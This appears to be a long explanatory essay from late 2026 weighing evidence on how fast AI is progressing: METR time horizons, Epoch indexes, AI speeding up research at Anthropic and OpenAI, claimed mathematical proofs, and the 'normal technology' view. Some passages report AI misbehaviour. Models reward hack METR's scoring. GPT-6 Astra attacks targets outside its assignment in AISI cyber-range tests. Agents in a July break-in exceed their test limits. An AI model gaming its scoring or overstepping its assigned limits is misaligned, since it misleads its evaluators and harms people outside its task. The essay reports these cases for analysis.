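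Their main prediction is that AI will mostly fail to replace people, and that employers will use it as an excuse to make jobs worse, with badly paid workers correcting the software's mistakes. Better models don't refute this, because it depends on what managers do as much as on what the software can do. The prediction would look wrong if employers handed whole occupations over to AI and the quality of the work didn't fall.

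Marcus argues, without relying on any definition of "meaning", that deep learning is good at producing answers that resemble its training examples but unpredictable in cases unlike them. This, he says, is why models invent facts and make absurd mistakes alongside brilliant answers. More data and bigger models will make errors rarer, he argues, but won't make the systems dependable enough for work in which mistakes have serious consequences. He thinks developers would have to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which use the explicit rules and variables of ordinary programs, to make them that dependable.

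Errors matter more as tasks get longer. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will complete a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time. Models now finish much longer tasks than they did in 2022, so they must be making fewer mistakes or catching more of them, an improvement that Marcus's essay gave readers little reason to expect. But researchers usually state a model's time horizon for a success rate of 50 per cent, and an assistant that fails at half its tasks may be impressive but isn't reliable. The July break-in also fits his view, since the agents were skilled enough to attack a company but did not reliably stay within the limits of their test.

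Marcus says the progress since 2022 proves him right. In July 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated the combination he recommends, because they did much better when they could run program code, which is a symbolic tool. He has a point, since the industry did overcome some of the weaknesses he described by giving models calculators, databases and programming languages. But the model controls when these tools are used and writes the code itself, so the system still depends on the part that Marcus distrusts. His theory also risks becoming impossible to refute if every success with tools and every failure without them counts as evidence for it.

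To his credit, Marcus has made a public bet on his view. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, following the plot of a new film and producing a book worthy of a Pulitzer prize. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if he wins, Brundage gives $20,000. The list tests range better than reliability, since a system could write one prizewinning book and still get ordinary facts wrong. The task about bug-free code comes closest to testing what Marcus has been saying since 2022.

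## The case that AI progress is real and fast

People who think AI progress is real and fast usually point to measurements by several organisations, which use different methods to test what AI systems can do. These measurements rise together, and they have risen steeply since 2024. Proponents also argue that AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so later improvements may come faster still. Faulty tests, such as those OpenAI found in its SWE-bench audits, weaken this argument, but less so if tests that other people built in other ways show the same rise.

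### How METR measures a time horizon

Researchers learn little from a percentage score once models get close to 100. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, instead measures the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then have a model attempt the same tasks. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and usually fail at tasks that take several days, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's 50% time horizon. Task length always means the time a person takes, and the model may need only minutes.

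The curve has a short equation:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the length of a task, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, both sides are zero and the odds are even.

In December 2025 METR published results for Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. If each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion, the two horizons imply a cut of about a third. On that basis, the model would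 have a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a 90% chance only on tasks of about seven minutes.

A journalist could truthfully report that AI now completes tasks of nearly five hours, or that it is fairly dependable only on tasks under half an hour. The choice also changes how fast progress appears to be, because the 50% figure was a record, while The Decoder noted that the 80% figure was about the same as for older models.

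Which figure matters depends on how much harm a failure would do. A programmer who can run a test and see at once that the code doesn't work may be happy with a model that succeeds half the time, but a hospital that can't easily spot a wrong dose would find 80 per cent far too low. It is therefore fair to object to quoting the 50% horizon alone, but the choice of horizon makes little difference to the trend, because the two have grown at similar rates over a longer period. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) summarises a METR report from May that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success and 1.5 hours for 80 per cent. That is an eightfold gap, or three doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the 80% figure is about a year behind the 50% figure.

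### How fast the horizon grows, and where the measurement fails

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in how much progress people should expect. METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and by Anthropic are about four months.

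| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 17 times | about 290 times |

The estimates differ partly because they rest on few models and different starting dates. When METR first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024, it had only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update. For the January version, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and the measured horizon of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March METR corrected its method again and cut some recent values by up to 20 per cent. These changes affect estimates of how fast the horizon is growing, but they are too small to cancel out growth of several hundred per cent a year.

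The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem. METR has few tasks that take a person more than a day, so when a model solves nearly all the others, METR has to guess where the curve would cross 50 per cent. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even the 12-hour estimate from May came with a range of 5 to 61 hours. Anyone who says that the horizon kept doubling on schedule through the second half of 2026, or that it levelled off, is therefore extrapolating.

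Models also sometimes get credit without doing the work, for example by exploiting a loophole in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Metavert reports that METR reviewed the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate. Counting these runs inflates the results for the longest tasks, where the most quoted numbers come from.

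### What the other measurements add

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model together. This makes it possible to compare two AI models that never took the same test, through other models whose tests overlap with theirs. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored 167 in September 2026.

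Epoch AI tests whether progress has sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to the data. These range from a single straight line to shapes that bend upwards, and include one made of two straight lines that break at whichever date fits the data best. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then the index has risen steadily by roughly 14 or 15 points a year. The claim that progress has been fast since 2024 is therefore well supported, but Epoch's figures give little support to the claim that it gets faster every year.

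FrontierMath Tier 4, also from Epoch, is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored about 98 per cent and Epoch declared the test saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in between after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections alone can't explain the rise, since the original set had enough sound problems for a strong model to score well above 5 per cent.

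AISI lets models attack simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, where an attack either works or doesn't. In September it reported on tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed a simulated attack through a supplier's software, against targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the increase reflects the model's tendency to overstep its instructions as well as its skill.

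The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5 per cent. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on its harness, the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and how it acts. ARC Prize got the lower score with the standard harness it uses to compare models, and the higher one with a harness that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the higher one shows what it can do with the best available equipment. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the test is true only with those features switched on. Even the lower score is more than a hundred times the best result from March.

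These measurements are less independent than they look. Epoch's index is built from benchmarks, so it partly repeats what they show. Companies also train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Nearly all the tests use problems that a computer can mark, because marking thousands of attempts by hand would be slow and expensive. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that models have improved a lot at tasks with a checkable answer, but much weaker evidence about work where people disagree over what a good result is.

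### How much AI speeds up the building of AI

The last step of the argument matters most for forecasts. If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and speed it up further. The end point would be *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs its successor without human help.

The fullest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

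The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

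A single jump could also look like a lasting change in the rate of progress. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic built its Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. The difference matters because a jump may happen only once, but even under this interpretation Anthropic sped up.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this because some of the models are unreleased. The newsletter writer Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a jump at Mythos and no other change. The case for a lasting acceleration is much stronger when it includes models that only Anthropic and METR have been able to test.

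METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then on a simple reading it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. METR says it is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, but it thinks other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025. In July METR (2026) had explained why such estimates are difficult. To work out AI's share of progress, researchers must first estimate how much the other inputs contributed, and companies mostly report the cases in which AI helped.

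Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, but both numbers could be right. Suppose AI makes 55 per cent of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45 per cent, such as waiting for a training run to finish, at its old speed. The whole process then takes 0.45 plus 0.55/12 of the old time, or about half, so research goes about twice as fast. A newspaper that reported "12 times" would badly mislead readers about the company's progress, even though it accurately reported what employees said.

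### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

In exchange for access, METR gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the causes of the speed-up would be "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

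Both sides of the hype debate can use this. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to make its progress look fast, and METR depends on companies' goodwill for access. Anthropic also offered one member of METR's team a job during the project, which they declined. But METR takes no money from Anthropic and has criticised it before. In May, METR (2026) rejected the company's reasoning about the risks of automated research and said that an internal staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

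Anthropic's earlier statements are hard to explain if it wanted to exaggerate. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the company had passed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a warning sign, so the company also had a reason to stay below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

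The doubling is a judgement by competent outsiders who saw the evidence, and readers have to decide how far to trust them. Their judgement is much better evidence than a company's own claim, but much weaker than a result others can reproduce.

### The smaller increase at OpenAI

On 18 November OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how its researchers use AI. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch index. That is about 17 per cent faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. Mother Jones described this as "only a small increase" and noted that OpenAI had released richer data than METR could.

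The two companies may really differ, since Anthropic could have found better ways to use its models in research. But the comparisons also differ, because METR compared Anthropic's recent models with its earlier ones, while the OpenAI figure compares OpenAI's models with the whole field's. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers together falls between the two results, which suggests neither company is typical.

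OpenAI also measured how often its coding agents finish research assignments without help, which is closer to ordinary work than a benchmark is. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The agents also did much better on some kinds of assignment than others, succeeding at 79 per cent of those to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

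METR's equation can convert these figures into time horizons, which are easier to compare with METR's own. If the typical task lengths in the two groups are about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, a curve through the October results crosses 50 per cent at about 2 hours 15 minutes and 80 per cent at about 16 minutes. For March, the same calculation gives about 50 minutes and 13 minutes. These estimates are rough, because a curve through two points has no margin for error and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data. But they show the same pattern as Claude Opus 4.5. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved.

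The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, bases a strong objection on the 80% figures. Some forecasters convert scores on the Epoch index into METR time horizons, and by September that method gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real assignments at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes). He thinks benchmark designers prefer tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and so leave out most of what makes real work difficult.

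Naam is right that the gap is large, and anyone who quotes a benchmark horizon as the length of job that AI can take over is making a serious mistake. But the 26.7-hour figure is a conversion from another index, and METR doesn't trust even its direct measurements at such lengths, so the conversion may account for part of the factor of 133. Some assignments may also have been impossible or badly described, in which case a person would have failed too. He discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies whose data he uses.

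Even so, OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. When the company surveyed 28 of them, 27 preferred working with its latest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. They also credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although one researcher said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had supplied key insights for the later model. AI is speeding up research at both companies, but mostly as an assistant to people who still choose what to work on.

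### Whether companies are simply buying progress

A sceptic can accept the measurements and still argue that they reflect how much companies spend. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents would have cost a customer about $2,400 in October, up from $1,500 in September. OpenAI's attempt at a famous mathematical problem in September took about 10,000 agents working in parallel and cost millions of dollars, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. If spending can't keep growing at this rate, progress will slow.

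This objection raises a reasonable point about the trajectory of progress, but the progress is real even if the new abilities cost millions. The post on METR's horizons predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already devoting a large share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which they reward a model for correct results. A company can make the jump from a small share to a large one only once.

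Several facts weaken the objection. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic, although compute for experiments and for running agents may have contributed. OpenAI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability has dropped by a factor of 40 a year. The company's figure is hard to verify, but even a much smaller drop would soon make today's most expensive results affordable. Customers also now pay for much of the spending. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, though nobody knows how long such growth can last.

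### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and those zeros determine how closely the count of prime numbers follows a smooth formula.

Mathematicians had reason to be suspicious of claims that AI had solved open problems. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten such problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the keeper of a list of Erdős problems looked at the claim and immediately saw that the model had only found published solutions he had missed.

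Alpöge's claim has survived much stricter checking. He wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can confirm that every step follows from the ones before it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that a day later, independent mathematicians announced that several different checking programs had accepted all of it. According to the article, the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had undiscovered bugs. But people also have to confirm that the statement the programs checked really is the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists can do by reading its few lines.

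In September OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for the flow of fluids can break down, along with a proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem. OpenAI also says its model has proved part of another great problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it has given the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, so outsiders have no reason yet to treat that claim as established.

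The checks on the Riemann proof confirm the theorem but don't show how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided Claude to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic could support his account by publishing the records of the work, including the failed attempts, and by letting mathematicians elsewhere try the same model on problems they choose.

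Even if Claude deserves full credit, the meaning of the result is uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky regards it as the warning sign that people had named in advance, because methods that work on anything testable should also work on improving AI. The article in Understanding AI considers the opposite possibility, that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. So far, OpenAI's uneven results with its own research tasks fit the second view better.

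### The claim that AI can break encryption

A claim about encryption that surfaced in late November has much weaker support. TechCentral.ie summarises a Guardian report that AI companies had an undisclosed "bombshell" that could undermine the security of banks and governments within months. The National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, then warned that recent, privately disclosed developments in AI were "a significant threat" to information security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent company and others signed an open letter urging organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that should resist even quantum computers.

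Much of today's encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easier than finding those two factors from 3,233, and for numbers of several hundred digits, no published method can find the factors in a useful time on an ordinary computer. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't change this, because cryptographers could already assume it was true when they looked for weaknesses.

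No company has published a method or a demonstration. The National Security Agency's warning and the joint letter from competitors suggest that the agency and the companies have seen something worrying, but they haven't said which kind of encryption is at risk, how quickly anyone could break it or how much AI contributed to the discovery. A company could prove the central claim without revealing its method. An independent cryptographer would multiply two secret primes to make a number of the size that banks use, and the company would find the primes. Anyone could check the answer by multiplying them. Until someone passes a test like that, the claim remains an unconfirmed warning. It is still sensible for organisations to replace their encryption, since quantum computers were already a reason to do so.

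### How recent forecasts have turned out

Several recent forecasts were much too cautious. OpenAI had every reason to exaggerate, yet it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, although NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) notes that mathematicians were already close and have learned little from the proof. According to Yudkowsky, a week before Alpöge's announcement forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who takes the risks of AI very seriously, had predicted that AI research would speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

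In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record when AI would outperform nearly all professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median answer, assuming it happens this century, was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the forecasters. It is too early to check those dates, but the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

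The best-known forecast of very fast progress is AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Its accuracy so far depends on the measure. Zvi calculates that METR's doubling at Anthropic puts the acceleration of research several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of tasks that AI at OpenAI and Google can dependably complete by a factor of more than 110. Kokotajlo said in November that an intelligence explosion now seemed likely "in 2027 after all", which suggests that he gives more weight to the evidence on research acceleration.

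The forecasts that were too low were about problems whose answers a computer can check, or scores on such problems, while the one that was far too high was about ordinary assignments inside a company. Anthropic could help show how large this difference is by publishing how often its own staff's agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, as OpenAI has done.

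## The view that capable AI will change society slowly

AI could be improving as fast as METR and Epoch AI report and still take decades to change how most people live and work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually while people stayed in charge of them. They reject the view of AI as something like a new species that may soon surpass human intelligence. They use the phrase to describe today's AI, predict its future, and recommend how to treat it.

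### The steps between a new model and a changed workplace

Talk of "AI progress" conflates several processes. Narayanan and Kapoor use *invention* to mean developing new methods, such as language models, and *innovation* to mean developing products that use them. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider process through which use spreads, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention, and a code editor that uses it is the product. Early adopters make simple apps with the editor, and society eventually adapts to software that people can tailor closely to themselves.

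An early breakthrough doesn't speed up the later stages, as factory owners learned with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Owners gained little from electrifying existing factories until they rebuilt them around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed their hiring and training. Each industry had to work out these changes by experiment.

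Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most damage. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software to predict what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

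Developers also can't speed up learning from the real world as they can speed up a simulation. By playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of the same kind of trial and improvement, because developers couldn't let thousands of unsafe cars learn from their crashes. Offices have a milder version of this problem, since much of what employees know isn't written down and a model can't learn it by reading.

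### Amdahl's law and the part that AI doesn't speed up

Computer engineers have a formula for the effect of bottlenecks. Gene Amdahl described it in 1967 for computers that split a task among several processors, and Morris cites it as a reason why AI's effects may lag behind its abilities. If AI makes a share *p* of a process *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole process runs this many times as fast:

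1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Suppose a company needs 100 days to bring out a new product: 60 for design and programming, and 40 for legal review, trials with customers and staff training. If AI makes design and programming ten times as fast, the 60 days shrink to six and the total falls to 46, making the whole process about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did the design and programming instantly, the other 40 days would remain, so the process could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

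Once the company has that AI, review, trials and training take up 87 per cent of its time. A further tenfold improvement in the AI would save about five days, whereas halving the time spent on those steps would save 20. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise institutions so heavily. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the cost of not replacing it is enormous and obvious.

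Amdahl's law is less reliable as a forecast than as arithmetic, because it assumes that the process stays the same. The company might drop a step or carry out two steps at once. It might also develop ten products in parallel, and so release far more of them even if each still took 46 days. AI could also take over more of the work. If it handled 95 per cent of the process at ten times the speed, the whole process would run almost seven times as fast. The argument for slow change therefore depends on how much of the work stays with people, and for how long.

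### Why "normal" means neither useless nor harmless

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep growing, unlike people who think AI is hype and expect its abilities to disappoint. They say they would expect AI to affect society slowly even if progress in methods sped up without limit. They noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users were disappointed. In their guide, they told these new readers that they might have misunderstood the essay. They wrote that neither a poor model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view.

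The title "AI as Normal Technology" invites misunderstanding. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Mounk told Narayanan that a technology on the scale of electricity still sounded fairly abnormal to him. Narayanan replied that everyone should take AI seriously, which doesn't really answer the point. The guide answers it better by explaining that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title but wouldn't have made clear what the essay was arguing against.

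Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to do the kinds of damage that earlier technologies did in capitalist societies, such as entrenching discrimination, eliminating many jobs in particular occupations, enabling mass surveillance and concentrating wealth and power. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, these dangers matter far more than extinction, because they come from people and companies using AI to pursue their own interests. They also expect harms that nobody can predict from the technology alone. Few people foresaw that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation hadn't arrived by the time they wrote the guide.

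Critics object to the word "normal" from opposite directions. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, which may be correct but has no bearing on whether the essay is right. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, treats the word as a rhetorical choice. Readers have reason to be alert to that, since the essay offers the phrase as advice as well as description. A teacher could accept the description, agreeing that AI resembles electricity, and still want to keep it out of her classroom.

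If new models are not evidence for or against the view, it has to be tested another way. Narayanan and Kapoor named the speed of adoption as a key measure to watch, and several organisations now track it.

### What adoption, output and jobs look like so far

Adoption looks much faster when measured by number of users than by hours of use. A survey that the 2025 essay cites found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. But most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, which implied a gain in labour productivity of less than one per cent at the time.

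More recent figures for American companies show steady growth. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) discusses a Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, with the question unchanged. At that pace, about six points a year, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031. It could happen sooner, because new technologies often spread faster midway through their adoption. But the survey counts a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or only uses it to write advertisements.

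Large companies are moving faster, but with little visible benefit so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published that August, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit was 37 per cent, slightly below the previous year's 39 per cent. This is what we would expect if the bottleneck argument is right, but the question measures only whether there was an effect, not how large it was. A company whose gain grew from tiny to large would be counted the same way in both years, and a company still reorganising may be spending money on the change before it sees the benefits.

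Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. By Amdahl's law, writing code 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 per cent if coding made up about 36 per cent of the work behind a release. This is only a rough guide, because some of the extra activity may have been code that nobody needed. The downloads suggest a further bottleneck, since AI doesn't give users more time to try new programs.

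The labour market as a whole fits the slow view, though parts of it do not. The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers but accepts their account of its economic effects. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he considers whether AI is normal. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his case, American growth has been average, unemployment is below 5 per cent, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that looked vulnerable to automation.

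However, averages can hide a sharp change in a small group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University (2026) found no widespread displacement in the latest update of their research on AI and employment, but among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Other causes, such as the end of the hiring boom in technology after the pandemic, could explain part of the gap. If AI is the main cause, the result fits poorly with the theory that change will take decades, because ChatGPT was less than four years old at the time. A company can leave junior posts empty without redesigning anything, so hiring may respond to AI well before productivity does.

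Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident than these figures justify. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June 2026 titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't". The evidence that AI hasn't replaced software engineers is much stronger than the evidence that it won't.

### Whether software can skip the slow stages

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because making a tool available takes far less time than learning to use it well. They are responding to people who expect rapid change, who often cite ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in about two months. Unlike electricity, which needed wires, motors and new buildings, a chatbot needs only a phone or computer that its user already owns. But ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason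 at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. About 12 per cent of American doctors surveyed in 2024 said they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before.

These numbers show that people don't all start using a new ability as soon as it exists. But they come from 2024 and 2025, before agents could do hours of work, so they are poor evidence about adoption now. The comparison with electricity also misses how easily software can be upgraded. A company that has built a model into its product can replace it with a better one without asking its customers to learn anything, whereas an electric motor bought in 1900 didn't become more powerful overnight. According to the guide, GPT-5 brought an improvement of this kind by choosing between quick and slow models automatically. The use of reasoning models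 then rose dramatically, so a change in the product had removed what had looked like a limit on how fast people change their habits.

### Whether AI research will be the first work to change

AI companies face fewer of these obstacles than hospitals or factories do. Their researchers build their own tools, do much of their work on computers and need no regulator's approval for most experiments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) forecasts that the leading American laboratories will automate large parts of their research within a year or two, and that their effective workforces will then grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI agents. If that happens, the laboratories could develop much better models before the rest of the economy has adapted to the current ones.

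Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would change society quickly. In their guide, they argue that powerful AI is limited mainly by data, permissions and trust, which developers can get only from the outside world, so a system can't remove these limits by improving its own design. They admit in a footnote that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Their August 2026 essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research" draws on two case studies, which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering on research questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can show that agents sometimes fail at such work, but not how often they fail.

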